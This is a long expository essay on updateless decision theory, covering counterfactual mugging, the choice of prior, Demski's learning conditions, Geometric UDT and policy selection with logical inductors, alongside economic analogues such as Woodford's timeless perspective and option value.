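Omega, however, rewards people for what they would do. If one person promises to pay but wouldn't, and another has never heard of commitment but would pay, an accurate predictor rewards only the second. So an agent can earn the prize without having promised anything. The objection is stronger as a point about reasons. Someone who promised can cite the promise as a reason to pay after Heads, but an agent that never promised needs some other reason to do what it would have promised.

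A real promise would also cover fewer cases than updatelessness does. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Monday and fills the boxes, which the agent will face on Wednesday. On Tuesday the agent, which considers only what its choices can cause, decides to make a general promise. It reasons that nothing can change Monday's forecast, so promising to take one box in this game would only lose it $1,000. It therefore makes an exception for all forecasts based on scans made before the promise. An updateless agent makes no such exception, and Monday's scan would have shown that. This difference may matter little for people, since hardly anyone has studied them closely enough to make such a forecast, but it could matter for a program whose code others already have.

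In the discussion under Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, people understand commitment in different ways. One commenter noted that philosophers sometimes use "resolute choice" for an ability to bind oneself internally, and sometimes for a way of taking one's earlier situation into account. Soto calls a decision theory *dynamically stable* if an agent following it never needs commitments, because the agent already acts as it would have committed to act. On this definition, an updateless agent has no use for a general promise. The commenter replied that this seems to beg the question, since someone who rejects updatelessness may not see a need for commitments as a fault.

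A real promise is also made at a particular time, by someone with particular beliefs. "What the agent would have committed to" is incomplete unless we specify both. Before the toss, an agent would commit to paying Omega, but once hints had made it nearly certain of Heads, it would commit to refusing.

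## From which prior should the policy be judged?

The saver in Amador and colleagues' model knows how likely each shock is and sets the spending limit accordingly. An updateless agent depends even more on its probabilities, because it keeps using them after it has learned better ones. Whether it pays in the mugging depends on its prior, since paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of Heads is below 10/11.

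### A rule from long ago

Central banks have a similar problem. Firms set their prices partly by the inflation they expect, so a bank benefits when they expect little. But once firms have formed their expectations, the bank can raise output for a while by allowing more inflation than they expected. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, analyses the standard model of this temptation. With one convenient choice of values, the best plan starting today has inflation of 2 per cent in the first year and halves it every year after that. A bank that may make a new plan every year will want to start each one with a burst of inflation. Firms learn to expect this, and inflation settles at 4 per cent with almost no gain in output.

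Woodford's remedy is to choose policy from a *timeless perspective*. The bank follows the rule it would have committed to at some indeterminate point in the past, when the rule could still have influenced what firms expect today. Like an updateless agent, it does this even though it never made the commitment. In the example, the rule means zero inflation from the start.

The bank also has to revise its model of the economy as data come in. Woodford points out that if every revision allowed a fresh start, the bank could always find some small revision to justify another burst of inflation. So when its model changes, the bank should adopt the rule it would have chosen long ago if it had known the new model then. It judges the rule from an earlier date but uses everything it now knows about how the economy works.

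An updateless agent could apply this principle. Suppose that after the coin has landed Heads, a laboratory reports that the coin was weighted to land Heads 95 per cent of the time. The agent would then evaluate the policy of paying as if the coin had not yet been tossed, but with the laboratory's odds. It would find the policy worth −$45 and refuse to pay.

This works for the bank because it can tell its model apart from the current state of the economy, and because firms have no reason to expect revisions to push inflation in a particular direction. A digit of pi is harder to classify because it is a permanent feature of the world, like a parameter in a model, but takes the place of the coin in Nesov's second mugging. An agent that counted it as part of the model would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit.

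Even economists disagree about which past viewpoint to judge a policy from. Blake, Jensen and McCallum would judge each rule by its average performance over the starting conditions it tends to produce, which gives a slightly different rule from the timeless one. Woodford objects that a rule could then score better only because its starting conditions were easier, but grants that the timeless rule can also be justified by assuming a fictitious starting point. The choice makes little difference for the bank as long as it cares almost as much about next year as about this one, but in the mugging, priors of 50 and 95 per cent give opposite answers.

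### When a fresh choice would be different

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies a government that learns privately each year whether its spending needs are high or low. Like the saver, it is biased towards spending now. If each year's needs are independent of the last, the best ex ante rule is also the one the government would choose afresh every year. If needs tend to persist, the two rules differ. After a year of high spending, the ex ante rule lets the government spend too much the next year too.

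This laxity discourages the government from exaggerating its needs. In a three-year version with the values from Halac and Yared's illustration, suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that needs stay the same from one year to the next. After a year of high needs, a rule chosen afresh would require the government to save 46.2 per cent of its remaining resources. Lowering this to 44 per cent reduces welfare by only 0.005 units if the government's needs really were high. If it was pretending, its needs will probably be low next year too, so it should be saving more, and it loses 0.014 units, nearly three times as much.

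This is closer to the mugging than the saver's lock is. A government with truly high needs carries out a lax rule that only harms it from then on, because of what it would have done if its needs had been low. If it could choose again, it would cancel the rule. Even without a predictor, then, fixing a policy ex ante can be valuable in a way that is not apparent from any later viewpoint.

But both of Halac and Yared's rules assume the same known probabilities of high and low needs. If needs were in fact independent from year to year, the lax rule would hurt a government that misreported its needs no more than an honest one, so it would bring no benefit. Their model gives an updateless agent a reason to keep using an early prior, but no way to judge whether that prior is good.

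### Judging without choosing a belief

An agent that doubts its prior might look for policies that are good under many priors. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a test of this kind for groups whose members disagree. In its example, Joe is 90 per cent sure that a pillow contains natural down, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it doesn't. They bet $100 and agree that the winner will pay $50 to replace the pillow, since they have to cut it open to settle the bet. Each expects to gain $35. But whatever the pillow contains, the $100 only passes from one to the other, and replacing the pillow leaves them $50 poorer between them. The bet is therefore worse for the pair than no bet under Joe's beliefs, Bob's beliefs and every mixture of the two. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such a judgement *belief-neutral*.

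Not all choices can be ranked this way. Suppose Bob instead suspects the pillow is poisonous, and suppose removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open is then worthwhile if the chance of poison is above one third. Joe puts the chance at 10 per cent and Bob at 90 per cent, so neither option is better under both beliefs.

An agent could apply the test to its own candidate priors. In the mugging, an agent that can't decide between 40 and 70 per cent for Heads can still adopt the policy of paying, because both are below 10/11. The test gives no answer if one of the candidates is 95 per cent, or if the agent counts the belief it holds after seeing Heads as a candidate. The test can therefore help with doubts about the coin, but not with choosing between the earlier and later viewpoints.

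Brunnermeier and colleagues intended their criterion for a different case, in which a planner knows that some people's beliefs are distorted. They set aside cases where people simply start from different priors. For a single decision-maker, they point to Bewley's theory, in which someone with several sets of probabilities leaves the status quo only if the change is better under all of them. For an agent undecided between 50 and 95 per cent, the answer would then depend on whether paying or refusing counts as the status quo.

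Another option is to blend the candidates into one prior. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) shows that this can fail for a planner who combines several people's views. A planner who worries that all of their beliefs may be distorted, and who respects unanimous preferences in one standard sense, must adopt one person's belief and ignore every mixture. A different unanimity condition allows mixing, but only if people have different tastes and some of them share a belief. An agent before and after the toss meets neither requirement, since it values money the same way at both times and its belief changes from even odds to certainty.

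### The same coin every week

In 2024 Demski argued that updateless agents have a deeper problem with their priors. Suppose Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, always because the same coin toss landed Heads. If it had landed Tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have paid on Heads. As in Nesov's original version, each payment is worth $4,950 ex ante, in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After two years it has given Omega $10,400 because of a Tails outcome that never happened.

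Demski expected readers to become uneasy as the weeks went by, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some commenters felt no unease, and one compared the story to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The comparison seems right, because the agent knows from the first week that the coin landed Heads and learns nothing afterwards that bears on the bet. If it should pay once, there is no obvious reason for it to stop. Demski later agreed that the story mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and thought another example made the case better.

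### Lizard World

When philosophers discuss counterfactual mugging, they assume that the agent's prior matches the story, with a fair coin and a reliable Omega. An actual agent would have to learn these facts. To learn about many kinds of world, it must start with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange possibilities.

Suppose the prior gives a 50 per cent chance each to being on Earth and being in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward visitors who would have refused to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is $1,000 and paying on Earth is worth $450 ex ante, refusing is worth ½ × $1,000 = $500 under the prior and paying is worth ½ × $450 = $225. The updateless agent will therefore refuse to pay, even after many years on Earth without seeing a lizard.

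The lizards could just as well reward visitors who would never carry an umbrella on Earth. An updateful agent that knows it is on Earth takes an umbrella when it rains, but an updateless agent gets wet because it still gives the reward in Lizard World its full prior weight. Making Lizard World less likely doesn't remove the problem if the reward is proportionally larger. With a prior probability of one in a thousand, the reward has to be about a thousand times larger than the harm of getting wet.

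Wei Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same trouble. One might never eat apples because, under its prior, God will reward it for abstaining after it dies. Demski agreed but thought that updateless agents were worse off. One difference is that an updateful agent can ignore Lizard World once it sees Earth, but nothing it sees in life necessarily rules out a reward after death.

Another commenter suggested that the strange worlds might cancel out, with as many lizards punishing umbrella-carriers as rewarding them. Demski admitted overstating the case, but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel out. Unless something makes these worlds cancel out, an agent with a broad prior will often act on possibilities that its own observations have ruled out.

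### Two conditions on learning

Demski stated two conditions under which an agent might avoid this. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and P₁, P₂, ... the beliefs it would reach by conditioning on what it actually observes. An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) if, for every *n*, there is a time after which all its decisions maximise expected value according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the same acts must eventually be best under the original prior and all the later beliefs. The weekly mugging violates the condition because paying is always better under P₀, while refusing is always better under P₁, which includes the result of the toss. Learning-UDT is therefore mainly a restriction on priors, allowing only those in which the lizards' influence eventually ends.

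*Eventual Learning* instead restricts how the agent chooses. At each time *t*, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with the prior P*f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. If *f*(*t*) equals *t*, the agent is fully updateful. If *f*(*t*) grows more slowly, the agent judges its policy from outdated beliefs that eventually include each thing it learns.

For example, let *f*(*t*) be a tenth of the number of weeks, rounded down. In the first nine weeks of the weekly mugging, the agent judges from P₀ and pays. In the tenth week it switches to P₁, which includes the toss, and stops paying. From its original prior, the nine weeks are worth 9 × $4,950 = $44,550, and on Heads the agent loses only $900. If Omega used a fresh coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because its out-of-date beliefs would never include the latest toss. It would also stop obeying the lizards once those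 beliefs included the fact that it was on Earth.

Demski didn't propose Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and he left open whether any prior could be broad enough to learn from while keeping strange worlds from interfering forever. Theorists who study learning often make a comparable assumption, that the world contains no traps, because an agent can't safely explore a world in which any step might be fatal.

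### Is a reason in the prior a good reason?

Demski presented the case against these conditions as a dialogue with an imagined Bayesian. The Bayesian argues that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its present situation only when it has a good reason, such as the prize on Tails. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore this reason once enough time has passed. In the example with a delay, every further week of paying is worth $4,950 under the agent's original prior, so before the first week the agent would sign a contract that stopped it from updating. Learning-UDT avoids this conflict by limiting how much one possible world can affect another. But the Bayesian says that unless the real world has such limits, this amounts to advising agents to be deluded.

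Demski replies that a reason in the prior need not be a good reason. The prize on Tails is a good reason to pay if the coin was fair and Omega really makes such offers. The philosopher telling the story can guarantee both conditions, but an agent with a broad prior has no such guarantee, and the lizards' reward gives the agent a reason of exactly the same form.

The Bayesian answers that an agent has to trust its own prior, because it expects that prior to describe the world better than any alternative. Demski thinks this holds only for alternatives that the agent can write out in full. Alice can believe that Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. The Bayesian replies that Alice can then adopt Bob's probability for rain by ordinary conditioning when she hears it, so she doesn't need a new prior.

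The Bayesian is right about the rain, and an updateless Alice can make "follow Bob's forecast" part of her policy. But she still uses her original prior to weigh the worlds in which she hears one forecast against those in which she hears another. Those weights give the lizards their influence, and trusting Bob about the weather doesn't change them.

Demski also doubted that an updateless agent would want to stay as it was, because no proof that it would was known in 2024. Demski and colleagues later proved theorems about self-rewriting that support the Bayesian position, but the theorems use the agent's own prior to evaluate changes, so they can't show that the agent should keep that prior.

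### Who supplies the prior?

In 2026 Demski conceded that needing a prior is a real disadvantage of updateless decision theory. The theory identifies a best way of choosing for each well-posed decision problem, but no single way that is best for all of them. An agent that has seen Heads can apply an updateful theory using only its current beliefs. To apply the updateless theory, it also needs to know the odds before the toss, which it can't work out from its current probabilities for Heads and Tails.

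Needing a prior is a small problem for an agent that comes with one, as Bayesian agents usually do in theory. It is a larger problem for people, who would have to work out what their prior is, including which mathematical truths it should already contain. One remedy Demski mentions is to store the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs, where the agent could revise it.

Dai isn't sure that priors are merely subjective, and sees finding the right one as a task for philosophy. A good prior would presumably give very little weight to worlds like the lizards'. Macé, Clifton and a co-author, who proposed open-minded updatelessness, similarly allow an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on the principles for choosing one, as well as after awareness growth. This is reasonable, but an agent has to act before philosophers have settled the question. It also needs to keep its reflections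 separate from its interests, because an agent that starts reflecting on priors only after seeing Heads has $100 to gain from concluding that its prior should have favoured Heads.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a more practical test of what an agent can safely learn before it chooses a policy. Suppose Omega pays $2 on Tails to an agent that would have paid $1 on Heads. Before the toss, a light shows H or T with equal chance, and the coin lands on the side shown 75 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores the light and pays on Heads averages ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50. If the light shows T, agreeing to pay is worth ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 1 = $1.25, and if it shows H, agreeing is worth −$0.25. An agent that looks at the light and agrees to pay only if it shows T therefore averages about $0.63.

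This assumes that when Omega works out what the agent would have done on Heads, it imagines the light as it actually was. If Omega instead always imagines the light showing H, an agent that refuses after H will never win the prize, and it should choose its policy without regard to the light. In general, an agent can't lose on average by learning facts that the predictor keeps the same when it imagines the alternative. The agent should learn as many of these facts as it can and then choose the best policy.

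This rule gives a clearer version of Woodford's distinction between the model and the current state. The laboratory's report about the coin is safe to use if Omega keeps the coin's weighting the same when it imagines the other result. The lizards remain a problem, however. They base their reward on what the agent would do if it were on Earth, so their hypothetical changes whether the agent is on Earth. The agent also has to know how its predictors work, and its beliefs about that depend on a prior too. Soto, who doubted that any general rule could settle which information to use, added that a predictor could punish an agent even for learning which prior it endorses.

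### Bargaining between branches

Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested treating the choice of policy as a bargain between possibilities, in which each gets some protection, instead of adding up their values with fixed weights. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a definite proposal. In its motivating example, an AI's builders don't know whether they really value rainbows or puppies. They give the two hypotheses even odds, and the AI will be able to find out which is true. It could produce rainbows worth 100 if the builders value rainbows, or puppies worth 90 if they value puppies.

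| Policy | Average value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Average value if each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, an updateless AI makes rainbows or puppies, whichever it learns people value. The last column covers the case where people who value rainbows also care about the rainbows the AI would have made if people had valued puppies, and the other way round. The AI then makes rainbows regardless of what it learns, because they are slightly easier to make. If people value puppies, they get no puppies, even though the AI knows what they want.

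*Geometric UDT* starts from the payoff an updateful AI would achieve under each hypothesis. Among the policies that improve on this payoff under every hypothesis, it picks the one with the largest product of improvements. In the last column, there is no such policy, since more rainbows in either world mean fewer puppies. The AI therefore makes what people turn out to value. By the original odds, this gives up 5 units on average but guarantees some payoff under both hypotheses.

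The chosen policy is still the best one under some prior, but that prior may differ from the agent's actual beliefs. *Geometric UDT* calls the first the fair prior and the second the honest prior. One commenter objected that if the values under both hypotheses really give both worlds equal weight, it is correct to make the rainbows that take fewer resources. Demski agreed for the case where the even odds describe what people care about. But if the odds express uncertainty about which values people really hold, Demski argued that an AI that can learn their true values would serve those values better, whatever they are.

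Awkwardly, the proposal makes the agent refuse to pay in the mugging. An updateful agent would refuse, so Heads and Tails each start the bargain from $0. Paying would give Tails $1,000 but cost Heads $100, and Tails has nothing to offer Heads in return, so they reach no agreement. Demski had noticed this difficulty in 2024 and hoped that paying might sometimes be part of a larger bargain.

Demski's rough calculation for the repeated mugging shows how much the result depends on the starting point. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times, with a prize of $10,000 each time. The bargain now starts from both sides having no money, so the agent maximises the product of what it ends up with on Heads and on Tails.

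| Times the agent pays | Money on Heads | Money on Tails | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then stop. An ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times, and an agent that started the bargain from the $500 it could keep by refusing would never pay.

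Bargaining also fails if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, because any change that raises expected utility under one lowers it under the other. The product can then never rise above zero, however large the gains under the remaining hypotheses. *Geometric UDT* acknowledges that this will be common with very broad sets of hypotheses, and suggests requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition.

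The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If the whole prior counts as one hypothesis, there is nothing to bargain over, and the agent behaves like an ordinary updateless one. If every possible world counts separately, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well in each as an updateful agent would, so it never gives up the $100 in the Heads world. With a division between these extremes, the agent doesn't have to trust one set of weights completely, but it must decide which possibilities get their own guarantee.

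## How long should an agent think before fixing its policy?

An agent that learns by calculating gets new probabilities each time it finishes a calculation. It could use any of these sets of probabilities as the prior for judging its policy, so choosing a prior means choosing when to stop thinking.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, December 2017) makes a precise proposal using a logical inductor, which works like a betting market. Simple programs buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and the price of a share is the inductor's probability that the statement is true. The prices improve from stage to stage as the programs get more computing time and more proofs come in. Pₙ denotes the probabilities at stage *n*.

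Suppose the agent has time to reach stage *n* before it must act. If it took the act that looked best according to Pₙ, it would be updateful about everything the market had worked out, so it does the following instead.

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, *m* = *f*(*n*). For example, *f*(*n*) could be the logarithm of *n*.
2. It uses Pₘ to estimate how well each of a set of policies would do. A policy here is a program that reads the later probabilities Pₙ and outputs an act.
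3. It fixes the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage *n* and does whatever the policy outputs when given Pₙ.

In symbols, the agent picks the policy *p* that maximises

Eₘ[*U*(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and the agent's policy in problem *x* is *p*],

where *U*(*x*) is the payoff in the problem numbered *x* and Eₘ is the average according to Pₘ. The formula has *x* in place of *n* because *n* may be too large a number for the early market to have traded any statements about it. The agent therefore estimates how the policy would do across all the problems that share the same early stage. If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, then problem 1,000,000 has its policy chosen at stage 19, and so does every problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. The policy itself can still use the true *n*, because it runs later.

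The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random. Without this, an agent offered $5 or $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 ends badly, and so never take it and never learn that the belief is wrong. The set of policies has to grow slowly, because if the agent adds policies faster than the market can assess them, the one with the highest estimate will tend to be one the market has overrated.

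In the mugging with a digit of pi, this agent pays if the digit is too hard for the market to calculate by stage *m*. At that stage odd and even look equally likely, so the policy of paying is worth $450. By stage *n* the agent knows that the digit is even, but it follows the policy and pays anyway. The agent also wins the million in Agent Simulates Predictor if it fixes its policy early enough for the slower predictor to reproduce its choice.

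### Early enough, but not too early

The answer depends on how fast *f* grows. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the market takes 1,000 stages to form sensible beliefs about predictors, 500 to calculate an easy digit, and 50,000 to calculate a hard one. Suppose also that the agent acts at stage 1,000,000.

| Rule for *f*(*n*) | Stage at which the agent fixes its policy | Sensible about predictors? | Knows the easy digit? | Knows the hard digit? |
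|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*/10 | 100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square root of *n* | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithm of *n* (base 2) | 19 | No | No | No |

For a mugging that uses the hard digit, the square root works well because the agent understands its situation when it fixes the policy but doesn't yet know the digit. With *n*/10, it would know too much about the digit and refuse to pay. With the logarithm, it doesn't know the digit, but it may believe that Omega never keeps its word, or that lizards will reward it for refusing.

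No choice of *f* handles the easy digit properly, because the market calculates that digit before its prices reflect how predictors work. A slower *f* always keeps the agent ignorant of more digits, but the agent then has to choose its policy using cruder beliefs and takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. To pay in muggings that use easier digits, an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

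Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings and decide how to respond at the very start. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. The agent learns some other facts too early for any *f* to help. In the case of the creator who runs only agents that will plant flowers, for example, the agent has to fix its policy before it knows that it exists. But if its starting axioms include facts about itself, it may never have been that ignorant.

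Slowing *f* doesn't prevent every mistake, either. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. If it crosses only because it is trying a policy at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing on purpose is safe, yet Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually refuse to cross. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". If the early market had a proof of S, the agent would cross only at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge whenever it crossed, and S would be true. The agent can therefore prove that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself, so the agent proves S and stays off the bridge. A slower *f* only delays the proof. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted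 it in the comments. If it is right, thinking longer can make an agent's policy worse even when no predictor is involved.

Demski calls the whole method a dirty hack, because it works only with a well-chosen *f* and provides "no guidance with respect to choice of f". An agent that looks at a problem with different amounts of computing power gets different pictures of what depends on its choice, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concludes that none of them is the correct one. Demski thought it would be surprising if there were a principled way to find the best stage, but also if there were nothing formal to say about it.

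### The value of waiting

Economists have formal models of when to put off an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for land that its owner can develop now or later but can't restore afterwards. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form, with two periods and all uncertainty ending when the second begins.

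Suppose that developing a valley now earns $10 million in the first period and $60 million in the second. Preserving it earns nothing in the first period and, with equal chance, either $100 million or nothing in the second. An owner who ignores the coming news about the valley's value as wilderness compares $70 million from developing now with an average of $50 million from preserving it throughout, or $60 million from developing it later, and so develops now. An owner who waits for the news can preserve the valley if it turns out to be valuable as wilderness and develop it otherwise, which is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = $80 million, or $10 million more than developing now.

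If *D* and *K* are the second-period values of developing and keeping the valley, the gain from being able to use the news is

E[max(*D*, *K*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*K*]),

or 80 − 60 = $20 million here. Fisher proves that this gain is never negative, whether or not the owner dislikes risk. Whatever the owner would have chosen blind is still available after the news, and sometimes something else is better.

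Thinking before fixing a policy resembles waiting before developing the valley, but the owner can calculate the value of waiting only because they know the possible news and its probabilities in advance. Though an agent can say that a digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even, it usually can't list the conclusions it might reach after a week of thinking about predictors, or say how likely each one is.

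The model also assumes that the information does no harm. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes Arrow and Fisher's case as one of independent learning, in which information arrives with time whether or not the owner develops the land. The value of the wilderness doesn't depend on whether the owner will get that information. In the mugging, what the agent can earn depends on what it would do with the information. If the digit is even, refusing is better by $100, and if it is odd, having the policy of paying is better by $1,000. By the economists' formula, waiting for the digit is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,000 = $500, which is $50 more than fixing the policy at once. But an agent that waits would refuse to pay on even, so Omega gives it nothing on odd, and its actual average is zero.

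Good's theorem is the general principle that free information never hurts, named after I. J. Good, who argued for it in 1967. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the principle clearly false. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and look before you act only when looking is a way of doing that. Policy selection fits this advice well, because the agent decides early how its act should depend on the later probabilities, and then looks.

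*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes how an agent can sometimes calculate the digit first and still collect the full $500. If the agent finds that the digit is odd, it adopts the policy of paying if anyone tells it that the digit is even. This costs nothing, because Omega will never really ask. If the agent finds that the digit is even, it refuses to pay. The method works if Omega imagines an even digit but leaves the agent's own calculation alone, so that the imagined agent still gets "odd", realises that it is in a hypothetical, and agrees to pay.

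If Omega changes the calculation too, the imagined agent gets "even" and refuses, and the real one gets nothing. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that Omega can't do this cleanly to a logical inductor. Its traders can work out the digit in too many ways, including encrypted calculations and random sampling, and Omega would have to falsify all of them along with everything connected to them. If Omega changes only the obvious ones, it could treat two agents differently because of how they calculated the digit, even though both know it. How much an agent loses by thinking too long therefore depends on details of the predictor that the agent may not know.

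Letting an agent think for longer without learning the digit of pi is also hard. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that treats not knowing which logical theory is true as the same thing as not knowing what computations output. But a powerful enough reasoner can calculate pi without being given the axioms.

### Thinking about how long to think

Suppose, nevertheless, that an agent could measure both dangers in the same units. In an invented example, an agent that fixes its policy after *t* days of thought loses 36/*t* from errors in the policy and 4*t* from reduced strategic advantage. The total loss, 36/*t* + 4*t*, is lowest when further thought reduces the first loss as fast as it increases the second, so 36/*t*² = 4 and *t* = 3.

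| Days of thought | Cost of errors | Cost of lost advantage | True total | Total if errors cost only 4/*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 17 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 | 40 | 36.4 |

An agent that knows these costs stops after three days, for a total cost of 24. An agent that wrongly puts the cost of errors at 4/*t* stops after one day, expecting a total of 8 but incurring 40. It would have to think for longer to correct its estimate, but it uses that estimate to decide whether to keep thinking. It could review the decision each evening, but on the first evening it would calculate that a second day would save 2 and cost 4. It would continue only if it had happened to discover the mistake during the first day.

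Small mistakes in estimating the loss from errors matter little. An agent that estimates this loss at 18/*t*, half the true figure, stops after about 2.1 days with a total loss of 25.5, only slightly above the minimum. Estimates that are off by a large factor do more harm, and an agent that has barely started thinking is most likely to make them.

The owner of the valley can wait when in doubt, because only development is permanent. The agent has no such safe default, because it can neither take back a fixed policy nor unlearn the digit of pi. There may be no stage at which it can fairly weigh fixing its policy too early against thinking for too long. Early on, it can't see its own errors. Later, once it has worked out that the digit is even, the prize it gave up in the odd case no longer looks like a loss.

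Choosing when to stop thinking leads to a regress. If thinking uses time and other resources, an agent should choose a good way of deciding, but that choice is itself a decision, which needs its own way of being made, and so on. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, notes that people do stop at some point in daily life and asks what makes stopping rational. One strategy that *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews is to judge behaviour by the quality of the deliberation that produced it, but this leaves open how much deliberation is enough.

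Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continues the regress beyond every finite level and shows mathematically that it produces a model of how the agent sees all its options, including every way it could improve its view of them. Within that model, the agent takes the option it perceives as best. So economists can describe an agent with limited reasoning as using the best procedure without contradicting themselves. This removes the threat of an endless regress, but it doesn't help the agent that stops after one day, which still paid 40 even though stopping then was the option it perceived as best.

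### Can an earlier stage choose *f*?

In a comment under Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another level. The agent would first run the inductor to stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use its beliefs at that stage to decide how its beliefs at stage *f*(*n*) should determine its use of Pₙ. With the base-2 logarithm and *n* = 1,000,000, the agent would use its beliefs at stage 4 to decide how to use its beliefs at stage 19.

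Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions on which facts to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An AI that is too updateless may hand control to beings that people don't believe exist, as with the lizards. One that is too updateful may miss the benefits of cooperating with agents that reason as it does elsewhere in the multiverse.

Soto replied that extra levels can help in particular cases, and that he and Demski had used some in their own work. Each level adds some protection against learning the wrong thing too early, but it also gives more power to a very early stage, which makes sillier decisions. The agent still has to know how fast *f* should grow. Soto thought no general solution was possible, because "too early" means having updated on too little and "too late" means having updated on too much. An agent could be sure of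 avoiding both only if it already knew which facts to use or had a lucky prior. He agreed with Demski that it makes more sense to study the human prior and the situations that agents actually meet.

The number of days, or the speed of *f*, is a simplification. Soto treats an updateless commitment as a list of facts on which the agent resolves not to update. Three facts give eight possible lists, from the empty one, which makes the agent fully updateful, to the one with all three. An agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second. When Soto and Demski built learning about logic into their framework, they still had to specify what the agent should update on. Soto calls this a free parameter because the theory doesn't determine it.

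If the early stage keeps learning, the question becomes how fast it should learn. Soto describes real agents as something like a small, quick reasoner that recommends policies to a larger one. The small reasoner learns much more slowly, so the larger one may pay Omega for a long time before the small one changes its mind. Demski's *Eventual Learning*, which uses out-of-date beliefs that slowly catch up, has the same structure. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) concedes in a note that the companion condition, Learning-UDT, doesn't specify a learning rate, so even an agent that updates immediately on everything would satisfy it. Demski wanted a rate slow enough for an agent to learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin each time, but that requirement rules out only the fastest rates.

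One commenter thought Soto was describing the wrong trade-off. An agent can know a fact when it chooses a policy, provided it doesn't use the fact in making the choice, and it can use the fact a moment later when it applies the policy. On this view, the agent needs to separate its calculations into stages so that others can follow the part that matters to them, and it can think about everything else for as long as it likes. The delay then does less harm, but someone still has to decide which facts belong in which stage.

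### Updating on computations only

To settle that, another commenter proposed that an agent update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin, but refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi instead and the agent has calculated it. The commenter liked this rule because it doesn't discourage clear thinking and still allows cooperation in Newcomb-like problems that actually occur. If muggings based on mathematics are rare enough to ignore, the 4*t* in the invented example disappears, and the agent can think until further thought isn't worth the effort.

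The rule has a drawback, which the commenter accepted. If an agent expects Omega to use a digit that the agent hasn't calculated, it would do better to leave the digit uncalculated, so the rule gives it a reason not to think. The commenter suggested that the agent could instead arrange to pay in some other way, for example by building another agent that will. But it would have to do this before it knew the digit, and Soto pointed out that it might choose the arrangement badly because it wouldn't yet have thought much about anything.

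Soto also objected that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. If the agent reads the digit in a printed table, it has made an observation and should still pay under the rule, but if it then checks the table by calculating the digit itself, it should refuse. The commenter answered that the line is clear for any particular agent, which has a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which observations reach it. Whatever it works out internally counts as calculation. A third participant added that even an unlimited reasoner learns from an observation which of several consistent worlds it is in, whereas a calculation has only one possible answer. These replies make the rule definite but don't explain why the agent should pay after reading the table and refuse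 after checking it. Soto granted that the difficulty might not matter in practice if all sufficiently capable agents drew the line in the same place.

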